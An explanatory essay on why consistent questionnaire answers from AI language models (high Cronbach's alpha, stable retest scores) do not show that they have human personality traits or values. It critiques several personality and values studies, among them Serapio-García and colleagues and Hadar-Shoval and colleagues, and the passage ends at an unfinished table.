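# Reliability mistaken for validity in personality and values questionnaires given to AI models

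## Reliability, validity and how models are given questionnaires

Psychologists measure personality and values mostly by questionnaire. A person rates a series of short statements, and the ratings combine into scores for attributes such as extraversion or benevolence. In recent years researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting what comes next, usually with further training to follow instructions. A model often gives similar ratings to statements about the same attribute, and its scores are often nearly the same when the questionnaire is repeated. Some researchers conclude from this consistency that the model has the attribute the questionnaire names. That conclusion confuses reliability with validity, which psychologists have long distinguished. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is systematic rather than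 random error. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended attribute.

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave a 44-statement personality questionnaire to three OpenAI models, twenty times each. GPT-5 averaged 4.27 for agreeableness on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across the twenty runs. The human data they used for comparison had a mean of 3.66 and a standard deviation of 0.72. From the small spread they inferred that the "measured personality traits reliably characterize each model", which treats reliability as evidence of validity. The comparison is a little odd, since 0.72 describes the spread among different people and 0.18 the spread among repeated runs of one model. Even if the score is as steady as it looks, the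 twenty runs establish only that GPT-5, under those settings, rates the agreeableness statements in about the same way each time. Showing that GPT-5 is agreeable would take further evidence.

*Vibe Check* (2025), a study of how users perceive chatbots' personalities, takes the same view. It had each of its models complete a short inventory thirty times and described the results as "coherent, repeatable personality profiles". Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave eleven inventories to 22 models in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* and found some of the personality scores very stable, but they warn readers not to take the profiles as evidence of psychological traits in the human sense.

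### The questionnaires and their scoring

Most of this research relies on a handful of questionnaires. Three of them measure the Big Five, the standard dimensions of human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Big Five Inventory, or BFI-44, has 44 items (an item is one statement or question), eight to ten for each trait. Its successor, the BFI-2, has 60 items in total. The IPIP-NEO-300 has 300 items, 60 for each trait, and respondents rate how accurately each one describes them. Items that are combined into one score, such as the agreeableness items, form a scale, and psychologists call the attribute a scale is meant to measure its construct.

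The fourth instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, is based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. The theory arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Each item describes a person, and the respondent rates how similar that person is to them. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) used a version with six answer options, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

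Agreement does not always point towards the construct. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of personalised robots, lists the BFI-44 items in slightly adapted wording, among them "I am helpful and unselfish" and "I tend to find fault with others". Agreement with the helpfulness item signals high agreeableness, so the item is forward-keyed. Agreement with the fault-finding item signals low agreeableness, which makes it reverse-keyed. Before averaging, the researcher flips every answer to a reverse-keyed item by subtracting it from the sum of the lowest and highest options. On a five-point scale:

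reversed answer = 6 − answer

A respondent who gives the helpfulness item a 5 and the fault-finding item a 2 therefore gets 5 and 4, an average of 4.5.

A model's score can depend on how a questionnaire's items are keyed. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 56 models, and five of them returned the same number for every item. The questionnaire's neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed items, such as "I worry about things", and 27 reverse-keyed ones, such as "I keep my cool". A model that answers 4 to every item, whatever its content, scores (33 × 4 + 27 × 2) / 60 = 3.1, close to the midpoint. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, the same model would score 4.0 and look rather neurotic.

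### Reliability

Classical test theory, the traditional formal treatment, splits each observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average that a respondent would get over endlessly many independent repetitions of the questionnaire. The error is whatever makes one sitting depart from that average. Errors therefore average out to zero, and they are unrelated to the true scores. Across a group of respondents the variances then add up, Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E), and reliability is the part that belongs to the true scores:

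reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

If a group's agreeableness scores have a variance of 0.50, and 0.10 of that is error, the reliability is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

The term "true score" is misleading, because T contains everything that stays the same across repeated measurements, including any constant bias. If a respondent exaggerates by half a point every time, its true score is half a point too high, and none of the exaggeration appears in E. The formula also requires a group whose true scores differ. If all the respondents share one true score, Var(T) is zero and so is the reliability, however little each respondent's scores fluctuate.

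Nobody can observe T, so researchers estimate reliability from the agreement between measurements that should share it. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research with language models, distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Internal consistency is the agreement among the items of one scale. Researchers most often measure it with Cronbach's alpha, which is computed from the variances of the items and of the total score. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between two sittings of the same questionnaire. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between versions that differ in wording or format but should mean the same thing. Lin gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the usual range for established human questionnaires. The BFI-2 has a test-retest reliability of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks in people.

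These methods count different sources of variation as error. A retest detects the effect of whatever changes between sittings, while a second form detects the effect of wording, so a high figure on one doesn't guarantee a high figure on the other. For example, a language model that always picks its most probable answer has almost perfect test-retest consistency for an unchanged prompt, but may answer differently when the prompt is reworded. *Large language model psychometrics*, a systematic review by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), reports that models often reach alphas above 0.8 on personality tests with fixed answer options, but that parallel-forms reliability on such tests is often low. Readers therefore learn little from a paper that calls a model's scores "reliable" without naming the kind of reliability.

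### Validity

Test developers commonly refer to *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes jointly with the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. Its 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses. Shepard's *Evaluating test validity* (2016) calls this a consensus definition. Bandalos's *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* (2018) quotes the same words but adds that no definition satisfies everyone in the debate. Lin cites a stricter, causal account by Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in it cause changes in the score.

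On either account, validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the questionnaire itself, and it does not automatically carry over from one population to another. Decades of research support interpreting a person's BFI agreeableness score as a measure of agreeableness, but, as Lin argues, that support does not extend to a language model merely because the model can produce plausible answers.

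The idea that an interpretation of test scores needs its own defence goes back to Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people which test performance is assumed to reflect, and used an invented test, X, to show how one might argue for such an attribute. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, that correlation is enough. If the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, the claim needs more support, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl therefore added further findings. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and patients with an anxiety state score highest among four diagnosed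 groups. X barely correlates with social class or vocational aims, which makes the ambition interpretation hard to maintain. The case for anxiety proneness rests on this whole pattern, including the correlations that failed to appear, and not on how well the items of X agree with one another.

The *Standards* sort validity evidence by source. Content evidence concerns whether the items cover the construct and make sense for an AI model. Evidence from internal structure concerns which items vary together. Correlation among the agreeableness items is only part of this evidence, since the theory also requires them to correlate less with the items of other scales.

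Researchers can also test validity by comparing questionnaire scores with other measures. Serapio-García and colleagues, for instance, checked whether a model's IPIP-NEO score for a trait correlates with its BFI score for the same trait (convergent validity) and less strongly with its BFI scores for other traits (discriminant validity). To test criterion validity, researchers compare scores with outcomes outside the questionnaire. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared models' scores on a sexism questionnaire with the language of reference letters the same models wrote for male and female candidates.

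The *Standards* also list the consequences of testing and the processes by which respondents arrive at their answers. Response processes are a problem for language models. Lin gives the example of the item "I worry about the future". Human anxiety presupposes a self that persists through time and can come to harm, and nobody has established that current models have one.

Comparing models with people also requires measurement invariance, meaning that the items relate to the construct in the same way in both populations. Without it, GPT-5's score of 4.27 and the human score of 3.66 are not on the same scale.

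### How reliability limits validity

Random error weakens every correlation that a score can have. If the errors in a questionnaire score X and an outcome Y are unrelated, the observed correlation equals the correlation between their true scores multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A correlation between true scores cannot exceed 1, so

|r(X, Y)| ≤ √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

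Low reliability limits how well a questionnaire can predict an outcome, even if it measures exactly the right construct. Lin gives the example of a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 and an outcome measured without error, where the correlation between them can be at most √0.40, or about 0.63. If the outcome has a reliability of 0.70, the maximum drops to √0.28, or about 0.53.

Reliability sets an upper limit on validity but no lower limit. Suppose a questionnaire's scores have a total variance of 1.0, with 0.1 from random error, 0.1 from the intended construct, and 0.8 from a steady habit of answering that is unrelated to the construct. Reliability is an excellent 0.9, and the ceiling on a correlation with a perfectly measured outcome is 0.95, but the score's correlation with the construct itself is only √0.1, or about 0.32. Reliability would also be 0.9 if the construct accounted for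 0.8 of the variance and the habit for 0.1, so the coefficient alone can't be used to tell the two questionnaires apart.

Suppose a bathroom scale reads four kilograms too heavy. A person who weighs 70 kg steps on it ten times and gets 74 each time, give or take a hundred grams. The readings are consistent but wrong, and more weighings on the same scale would never reveal the error. Finding it takes a second scale or a known weight. Because the scale adds the same four kilograms to everybody, it still ranks people correctly, and its readings correlate almost perfectly with their real weights. The error only affects claims about level, such as the claim that this person weighs 74 kg. "GPT-5 is more agreeable than the average person" is also a claim about level.

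If the needle sticks at 74, one person's repeated readings look even better than before because they have no spread at all, but the scale measures nothing. Lin gives the similar example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which returns its maximum reading every time. Weighing people of different weights is necessary to distinguish a stuck needle from a working scale. Running a questionnaire repeatedly on a single model amounts to weighing the same person repeatedly.

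### How models take the questionnaires

A researcher who gives a questionnaire to a model has to make several decisions that human testing leaves implicit. These decisions affect both the scores and which statistics the researcher can compute from them.

Studies also differ in what the model's context contains when it answers. Fedorinina and colleagues put each whole questionnaire into a single prompt, and Sakai and colleagues presented the items one after another. Meyer and colleagues gave every item in a fresh context, and Jung and colleagues also asked each item separately, to keep order effects small. This difference matters greatly for internal consistency. Within one conversation, a model's earlier answers are part of the text from which it predicts the next answer, so an accidental first rating can make later ratings agree with it. Lin treats consistency that arises this way as a property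 of continuous text, not as evidence of a construct. It also violates the assumption behind the formulas above that errors are unrelated, so the formulas count shared error as true score.

Researchers also differ in how they extract the answer. Most let the model write a number and take it from the text. A model also assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol, and Serapio-García and colleagues used these to select the most probable of the permitted answers, "1" to "5". Jung and colleagues preferred written answers, citing earlier work that found them more reliable than first-symbol probabilities on multiple-choice tasks. Researchers also need a rule for refusals and malformed replies. Sakai and colleagues repeated the question until they got a valid number, whereas Fedorinina and colleagues kept the gaps in the data as part of the model's behaviour.

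Temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, directly affects how stable a model's answers appear. Suppose a model answers an item with 3, 4 or 5, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. At temperature 0 it answers 3 every time, with a standard deviation of zero. At temperature 1, the same model draws answers in proportion to those probabilities and averages 3.85, with a standard deviation of 0.79. Averaging nine such items, drawn independently, into a scale score reduces the standard deviation across runs to about 0.26. A low temperature or averaging over items can therefore easily produce a small standard deviation between runs.

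Average scores may be more stable. Sakai and colleagues tested the two older models at five temperatures from 0 to 1 and found that the spread changed while the averages stayed largely the same. But Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, tested six smaller models at temperatures up to 2 and found that neuroticism scores fell (r = −0.59) and extraversion scores rose (r = 0.50) as temperature increased. They ran each setting only once, so they could not separately estimate chance variation at a fixed temperature.

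The last choice is whether the model answers as itself or, under a persona prompt, as a described person. The distinction is not always clear. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou assigned no character, but their prompt told the models to respond "as if you were a human taking a personality test". Serapio-García and colleagues used personas to create variation, because alpha and correlations need many rows of data that differ from one another. One model under one fixed prompt at temperature 0 gives the same row every time, which leaves alpha undefined. They combined 50 short biographies ("I like to garden", "I drive a truck") with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, for 1,250 simulated respondents per model. *The Personality Trap* (2026) also computed alpha across personas played by a single model. The highest BFI value was 0.99, and the paper interprets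 the values as a sign that the models were "consistently embodying coherent, personality-driven personas".

| What varies in the data | What a researcher can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one model, one run | Scale scores, with no estimate of error | Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, at any one temperature |
| Repeated runs of one model | Mean and spread across runs; alpha only if the answers differ between runs | Sakai and colleagues; *Vibe Check* |
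| Wording or format, for one model | Share of answers that stay the same | Jung and colleagues |
| Personas played by one model | Alpha, factor structure and correlations with other measures, across personas | Serapio-García and colleagues; *The Personality Trap* |
| Different models | The same statistics across models, and a retest correlation if each model answers twice | Meyer and colleagues |

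Researchers have not agreed on whether to treat a model as a population or as an individual, which Ye and colleagues describe as the underlying choice. Serapio-García and colleagues had to treat models as populations to apply the full set of human validation statistics. Jung and colleagues treated each model as one individual and left out alpha and factor analysis, arguing that both require a proper sample of individuals and that nobody yet knows how to draw one from language models. Instead, they counted how many answers stayed the same when they changed the wording of the item, the order of the options or the punctuation at the end of the prompt.

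## The argument from consistent answers to a trait in the model

Researchers who infer a trait from consistent answers rarely write out the steps. For example, they may observe that a model's answers to the agreeableness items are highly consistent with one another and conclude that the model is agreeable. This inference requires five premises.

1. The coefficient describes variation among the right kind of respondent, namely the kind that the conclusion is about.
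2. The items agree because of a common cause in the respondent, and not because of answering habits or wording that makes it obvious which items belong together.
3. The agreement survives changes in the order and phrasing of the items.
4. The common cause is the construct that the scale measures in people.
5. The construct shows in conduct outside the questionnaire.

None of these premises follows from a high alpha, which shows only that the items agree. The research that supports the premises for people does not carry over to a language model, so someone has to provide new evidence for them.

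Suppose an actor fills in an extraversion scale fifty times, each time as a different character. The items will correlate strongly across the characters, because each one is consistently loud or shy throughout the scale. The reliability coefficient can be sound, but it describes the characters and doesn't show whether the actor is extraverted.

If a model's answers agree because of an answering habit, the score measures that habit, as with the five models that gave every IPIP-NEO item the same number. Answers can also agree because the model recognises the wording. A model can learn from its training text that "talkative" and "the life of the party" describe the same sort of person, and rate the two items alike without having any tendency to be sociable.

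If a model's answers no longer agree when researchers reorder or reword the items, the result applies only to one version of the questionnaire. People's answers also shift a little with wording, so it is reasonable to expect a model's answers to be about as stable as theirs.

A stable common cause might also be something other than the human construct. A tendency to give flattering self-descriptions, or skill at keeping up an assigned role, could make a model's answers to the agreeableness items consistent with one another however the items are worded. The researcher would then have found something real but mislabeled it as agreeableness.

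The premise about conduct matters because agreeableness in a person is a disposition to act and feel in certain ways. If the score has no connection with how a model writes, bargains or responds to criticism, then "the model is agreeable" means no more than "the model gives high ratings to agreeableness items". Failed predictions across many relevant tasks would be strong evidence that the connection is missing, but a single failure would not be enough, since even in people a personality score predicts any one act only weakly.

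If a premise is false, the questionnaire gives no good reason to think the model has the trait, though the model may still have it.

### The strongest case for personality scores

Serapio-García and colleagues have done more than anyone to supply the missing evidence. Their work appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They distinguish reliability from validity, warning early in the preprint that reliable answers to an agreeableness questionnaire may not reflect a model's tendency to behave agreeably in other tasks. They count a model as validly expressing a trait only if its answers pass all their tests of reliability and validity.

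The researchers tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Six were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and the other twelve had further training to follow instructions. Each model played the 1,250 simulated respondents (50 biographies in 25 prompt formats) and answered 419 items as each of them, giving 523,750 answers per model. Because the same 1,250 respondents answered every questionnaire, the researchers could correlate their scores on one with their scores on another.

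For reliability, they required alpha and two related coefficients, Guttman's lambda 6 and McDonald's omega, to be at least 0.70. One coefficient is not enough because the coefficients can disagree. On the conscientiousness scale, the base model PaLM 62B had an alpha of −0.55, which means that the items tended to vary in opposite directions, but an omega of 1.00.

To test convergent and discriminant validity, they correlated each trait's score on the IPIP-NEO with its score on the BFI. They then subtracted the average absolute value of the trait's correlations with the other traits, and required a difference of at least 0.40.

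| Model | Alpha across the five IPIP-NEO scales | Average correlation, same trait | Average gap to different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
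| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Base models failed almost completely, and results for the instruction-tuned models generally improved with size. All of these models are now old, but the trend gives no reason to expect newer ones to do worse.

The GPT-3.5 Turbo row is the most instructive because its alphas are excellent and its two questionnaires agree, yet its gap falls far short of the required size. A same-trait correlation of 0.84 and a gap of 0.28 imply an average absolute correlation of about 0.56 between different traits, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o. In people, the Big Five are only weakly related. Something other than the five separate traits was apparently moving the scores together, and alpha could not have revealed it because each alpha is calculated from a single scale.

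The design also addresses part of the premise about order and phrasing. The models answered each item in a fresh context, so no answer could influence a later one. The coefficients stayed high across 25 combinations of introduction and answer format, though the wording of the items did not change.

The researchers then used 11 scales from four other questionnaires, covering mood, aggression, values and creativity. Agreeable respondents should report less aggression, for instance, and open ones more confidence in their creativity. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with valuing conformity and 0.59 with valuing security. The researchers counted a scale as valid if its correlations matched or exceeded those in people. That rule is generous, because a correlation much stronger than the human one also departs from the human pattern.

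Serapio-García and colleagues saw a further weakness in having validated a questionnaire against other questionnaires, since nobody had validated those for language models either. So they turned to a writing task. They wrote prompts that set one Big Five trait at one of nine levels, using 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely". Combining these prompts with the 50 biographies gave 2,250 profiles. Under each profile, four of the largest models took the IPIP-NEO and, separately, wrote social-media status updates. Software built to estimate personality from text then rated the updates. Questionnaire scores and text ratings correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people.

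This is real evidence about conduct outside the questionnaire, but the comparison with people flatters the models. The same instruction stood behind both measurements. If a prompt makes a character extremely talkative, a capable model will endorse the talkative items and also write talkative posts. Suppose the prompted level correlates 0.90 with the questionnaire score and 0.75 with the text rating, and nothing else connects the two. Their correlation will then be

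0.90 × 0.75 = 0.68

which is about what the researchers found. The numbers are only illustrative, though the second is typical of the study, where prompted levels correlated between 0.68 and 0.82 with the text ratings, depending on the model. Nobody had told the people in the earlier study to be extremely talkative before they filled in the questionnaire, and then told them again before they posted. A harder test would keep the instruction fixed and ask whether the remaining differences in questionnaire scores still predict differences in the posts.

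The writing task does show that a large instruction-tuned model carries a described character from a questionnaire into another kind of text. Someone who deploys a chatbot with an assigned personality could use the questionnaire to check whether the assignment has worked. Whether the model has a personality when nobody assigns one is a separate question, and the answer depends on the premise about the right kind of respondent. Every alpha in the table reflects variation among characters. Some of the 50 biographies even state the trait. One begins "I've depression and anxiety so I don't really go out a lot", and another includes "I'm usually very shy". The first of these gives a model enough information to answer dozens of neuroticism items in the same direction, so the consistency comes from the biography.

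In an appendix, Serapio-García and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on factor analysis, the usual check on whether items group together as the theory says. First, they were not constructing a new test. Second, their 1,250 respondents were 50 biographies copied into different prompt formats, which did not give the random individual variation that factor analysis needs. Third, and most important in their view, they scored each trait as a plain average of its items, so they considered a check of the factor structure unnecessary as long as the scores passed the other tests. This last reason is the least convincing. Good correlations with other measures can justify using a score for prediction, but a claim that the score represents a human trait also depends on whether the items group as they do in people.

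Serapio-García and colleagues ran an exploratory factor analysis anyway, "with great caution", on the 13 models whose data met the minimum requirements. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72% of the IPIP-NEO items loaded on the factor they belong to in people. For Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, the share was below 45%, although Mixtral's alphas were mostly above 0.90. Scores based on these factors correlated with the ordinary scale scores at 0.73 on average for Flan-PaLM 540B, but at only 0.38 for neuroticism. For GPT-4o, the average correlation was 0.71, and the correlation for extraversion was 0.41. The researchers describe the result for the two best models as imperfect but relatively strong, which seems fair.

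Their overall conclusion is narrower than the usual summary. They found that personality measurements of some models are reliable and valid "under specific prompting configurations", and they call the personality "synthetic" throughout. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* presents the work as "the first scientifically validated personality test framework" for popular chatbots. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García describes it as a framework for validating a given AI evaluation and testing how well it predicts behaviour. That describes a procedure that a particular model can pass or fail.

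### Forty runs of four chatbots

The best-known case for values rests on much less data. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) examined whether chatbots bring values of their own into mental health care. In August 2023 they gave Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 57-item revised Portrait Values Questionnaire ten times each. They compared the resulting profiles with data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. All four scored above the human median on universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature) and below it on power and achievement.

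The prompt told each chatbot that its creators had "designed you to have a certain personality style" and asked how well each statement fitted the style they wanted. A high universalism score may therefore reflect the chatbot's guess about what its developers intended. The chatbot could guess correctly and answer the same way every time even if universalism didn't guide anything it does.

Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.739 for tradition to 0.966 for stimulation, and the other eight values all reached at least 0.871. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues computed these figures from 40 runs pooled across four chatbots, so the 40 rows of data are not independent respondents. If each chatbot had returned the same profile on every run, the data would contain only four different profiles, and every correlation would rest on four points. The actual data seem to be partway to that extreme. In the combination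 of values that best distinguished the chatbots, about 92% of the variance was between chatbots rather than between runs of the same one. The share for a typical value will be lower, because the procedure selects the combination that differs most between chatbots.

Counting runs as respondents makes weak evidence look strong. A correlation of 0.32 is statistically significant at the 5% level with 40 independent respondents, but with only four, the correlation has to exceed 0.95. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.615 between conformity and tradition, neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle, and counted it as support for the theory. That correlation is well above the threshold for a sample of 40 but far below the threshold for a sample of four.

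They also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a structure specified in advance can reproduce the observed correlations among items. It apparently used the same 40 pooled rows. They fitted a separate model for each of the ten values, and asked for fit indices above 0.90 on two measures, the CFI and the TLI. The results were as follows:

- Conformity, security, tradition and self-direction met both cut-offs.
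- Power missed one of them, with a TLI of 0.845.
- Universalism missed both, with a CFI of 0.869 and a TLI of 0.803.
- Achievement, hedonism and stimulation have three items each, and a one-factor model of three items has no degrees of freedom left with which to test its fit.
- The model for benevolence did not converge, meaning that the software found no stable solution.

So only four of the ten values passed the study's own test. The discussion still reports acceptable fit and high loadings for nine, and concludes that the analysis established construct validity.

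Even if all ten separate models had fit well, they would have shown only that the items for each value belong together, not that the ten values are distinct or that they form Schwartz's circle. The correlations between values are relevant to both questions, and they are mixed. The theory groups security with conformity and tradition, yet security correlated −0.46 with conformity and −0.41 with tradition. Self-direction and stimulation are also neighbours in the theory, but they correlated −0.47. The scoring method subtracts each respondent's own average, which lowers all such correlations a little, but not nearly this much.

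Forty runs of four chatbots can support a description of those four chatbots. Under this prompt, in August 2023, each returned a fairly steady profile that differed from the others. A claim about how values are organised in language models generally would rest on a sample of four, because each model counts once however many times it was run.

A follow-up three months later suggests the structure was fragile. Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), in *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models*, gave the same questionnaire to the same four chatbots, this time with 20 runs each. The alphas were as high as before, from 0.802 to 0.980, but the correlation between conformity and tradition fell from 0.615 to 0.048, and the one between benevolence and universalism, another neighbouring pair, fell from 0.453 to 0.001. Some other relationships held, such as the negative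 one between benevolence and conformity. The chatbots may have changed in the meantime, but even if they did, the high alphas did not indicate that the relations between the values had shifted.

The factor models fitted better the second time, and all seven that could be tested reached 0.90 on both indices. By then the researchers had allowed the error terms of some items to correlate wherever the software indicated that this would improve the fit. They expected such correlations from the nature of the data and say that they needed only a few. Still, adjusting a model after looking at the data makes a good fit easier to obtain, and having only four systems behind the 80 rows gives little protection against fitting chance patterns.

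Both studies also gave the chatbots dilemmas. In the first study, one mental health dilemma set universalism against power and another set self-direction against tradition. All 80 answers favoured universalism or self-direction, and Hadar-Shoval and colleagues took this as evidence that the profiles predict choices. But because every chatbot chose the same option every time, we cannot tell from the choices whether a higher score makes that option more likely. GPT-3.5, the only chatbot that did not score above the human median on self-direction, still chose self-direction in all ten runs.

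The follow-up's primary-care dilemmas are more informative because they produced some variation. In a dilemma about allocating flu vaccines, GPT-3.5, the only chatbot that scored above the human median on power, chose the power option in 90% of its runs, while the other three almost always chose universalism. A valid score should produce that pattern. The pattern did not appear in the dilemmas about dialysis at the end of life and about contraception, where GPT-3.5 always chose self-direction despite scoring above the human median on tradition and below it on self-direction. It might still have ranked self-direction above tradition, because comparing its scores with people's does not show how it ranked the two values. The only apparent match between scores and choices is therefore GPT-3.5's in the vaccine dilemma.

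Hadar-Shoval and colleagues write of "value-like constructs", state that the models do not possess human values, and call for larger samples. Their careful wording addresses whether a chatbot can hold values in the human sense, but the inference from pooled runs to a structure inside the models is just as uncertain whatever that structure is called.

### Alpha in recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use a high alpha to support claims about personality or validity. The three below also offer other evidence, and in each the researchers measured the consistency of characters they had assigned.

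*The Personality Trap* started from 826 simulated answer sheets for the EPQR-A, a 24-item yes-or-no questionnaire that covers extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism and includes a scale for socially desirable answers. Five models turned each sheet into a description of a person and then answered the questionnaire as that person. Alpha for extraversion was between 0.95 and 1.00, compared with −0.15 to 0.06 for randomly generated sheets with the same proportion of yes answers to each question. *The Personality Trap* concludes from this contrast that the models embody coherent personas. The comparison is too weak, however, because each answer on the random sheets was drawn independently. Their alpha therefore had to be near zero, and anything that linked a persona's answers would have produced a higher one.

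One such link is copying. One item on the questionnaire is "Do you tend to keep in the background on social occasions?", and one model described a persona as someone who "rarely stays in the background during social occasions", which practically gives the answer to a model that reads it. *The Personality Trap* points out the resemblance and therefore reports a second test, in which the personas also completed the BFI. Extraversion scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model, and neuroticism scores at between 0.70 and 0.93. These correlations are better evidence than the alphas, although both questionnaires include an item about being talkative. Psychoticism should correlate negatively with agreeableness, but the correlation was close to zero in four models and positive, at 0.44, in the fifth.

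The inference is most explicit in work on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) gave it to models that played 100 short character descriptions. Most models had alphas of around 0.8, similar to those in people. The researchers also added sentences to the descriptions that should raise or lower a particular score, and in large instruction-tuned models the scores moved in the expected direction in 95% to 100% of cases. The paper concludes that the MMPI "is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in large language models", although its introduction says that such models lack intrinsic psychological traits.

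The shifts are less impressive than the percentages suggest. One added text describes a character as "haunted by compulsions such as counting and saving unimportant things", and one would expect any model that understands the sentence to score higher for obsessiveness. The result supports the MMPI as a test of whether a model can play a part. The study is stronger in its use of the MMPI's built-in checks for careless or uniform answering, habits that few studies examine so directly. Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded one model, Falcon-7B Instruct, because it had answered "true" to 96% of the statements, and they found that alpha tended to be lower in models that contradicted themselves often.

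They also looked for links to behavior. Models with higher defensiveness scores gave longer answers to quiz questions, with rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.81 on two sets of questions. Models with higher depression scores changed their answers more often when the request became rude, with a correlation of 0.78 on one set, but answers on the other set stayed consistent. Changing a quiz answer after a rude request is not what clinicians mean by depression. The reported significance levels imply that only about eleven models were compared, and with 18 scales to choose from, a few large correlations could arise by chance.

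Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the claim in the subtitle of *Elder-Sim*, "A Psychometrically Validated Platform for Personality-Stable Elderly Digital Twins". They built simulated patients and carers for training and research in elderly care, and wanted them to stay in character from one conversation to the next. Each character's prompt contained its Big Five scores as numbers, such as 4.0 for neuroticism. Six characters went through ten scenarios, such as a family conflict or a bereavement, five times each, and the researchers rated the responses for the five traits with a rubric.

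With the prompt alone, the average alpha was 0.70. A memory of past conversations left it almost unchanged, a structured account of the character's beliefs and coping habits raised it to 0.89, and further training on data about older adults in China raised it to 0.94. Test-retest reliability rose from 0.86 to 0.96, and accuracy in telling the characters apart rose from 83% to 97%.

These measurements suit the stated aim. If the problem is a simulated patient who is anxious on Monday and carefree on Tuesday, it makes sense to measure steadiness, and comparing the versions shows what improves it. But "validated" implies more than that, because a character could be steady and distinct and still express the wrong level of neuroticism, or an anxiety unlike that of any real patient. None of the three reported measures compares each character's rated traits with the numbers in its prompt, which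 would be the obvious check. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no external measure of personality and no blinded human raters, and that they did not compare the simulated patients with real older adults.

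## What Cronbach's alpha computes, and from whose variation

Cronbach's alpha compares how much respondents differ in their total scores with how much they differ on the separate items. Each variance in the formula is a variance across respondents, so alpha always describes a group. In studies of language models, the researcher decides what that group consists of, and the same model can yield an undefined alpha or an alpha of 0.9 depending on that choice.

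### The formula

Take a scale with k items, and let a respondent's total score be the sum of the answers. Then

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

The variance of the total score equals the sum of the item variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of items. If the items do not vary together, the covariances are zero, the total variance equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. The more the items rise and fall together from one respondent to the next, the more the total variance exceeds that sum and the closer alpha gets to 1.

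Suppose four items each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a covariance of 0.5. There are six pairs, so the total score has a variance of 4 + 2 × 6 × 0.5 = 10, and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.80. Alpha is negative when the total score varies less than it would if the items were unrelated, as happened with PaLM 62B on the conscientiousness scale.

If all items have the same variance, alpha depends only on the number of items and their average correlation r:

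α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the four items above, this gives 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.80 again. When the item variances differ, the second formula gives the alpha for the items rescaled to equal variance, which is usually close to the ordinary alpha.

| Average correlation between items | 3 items | 10 items | 30 items | 60 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
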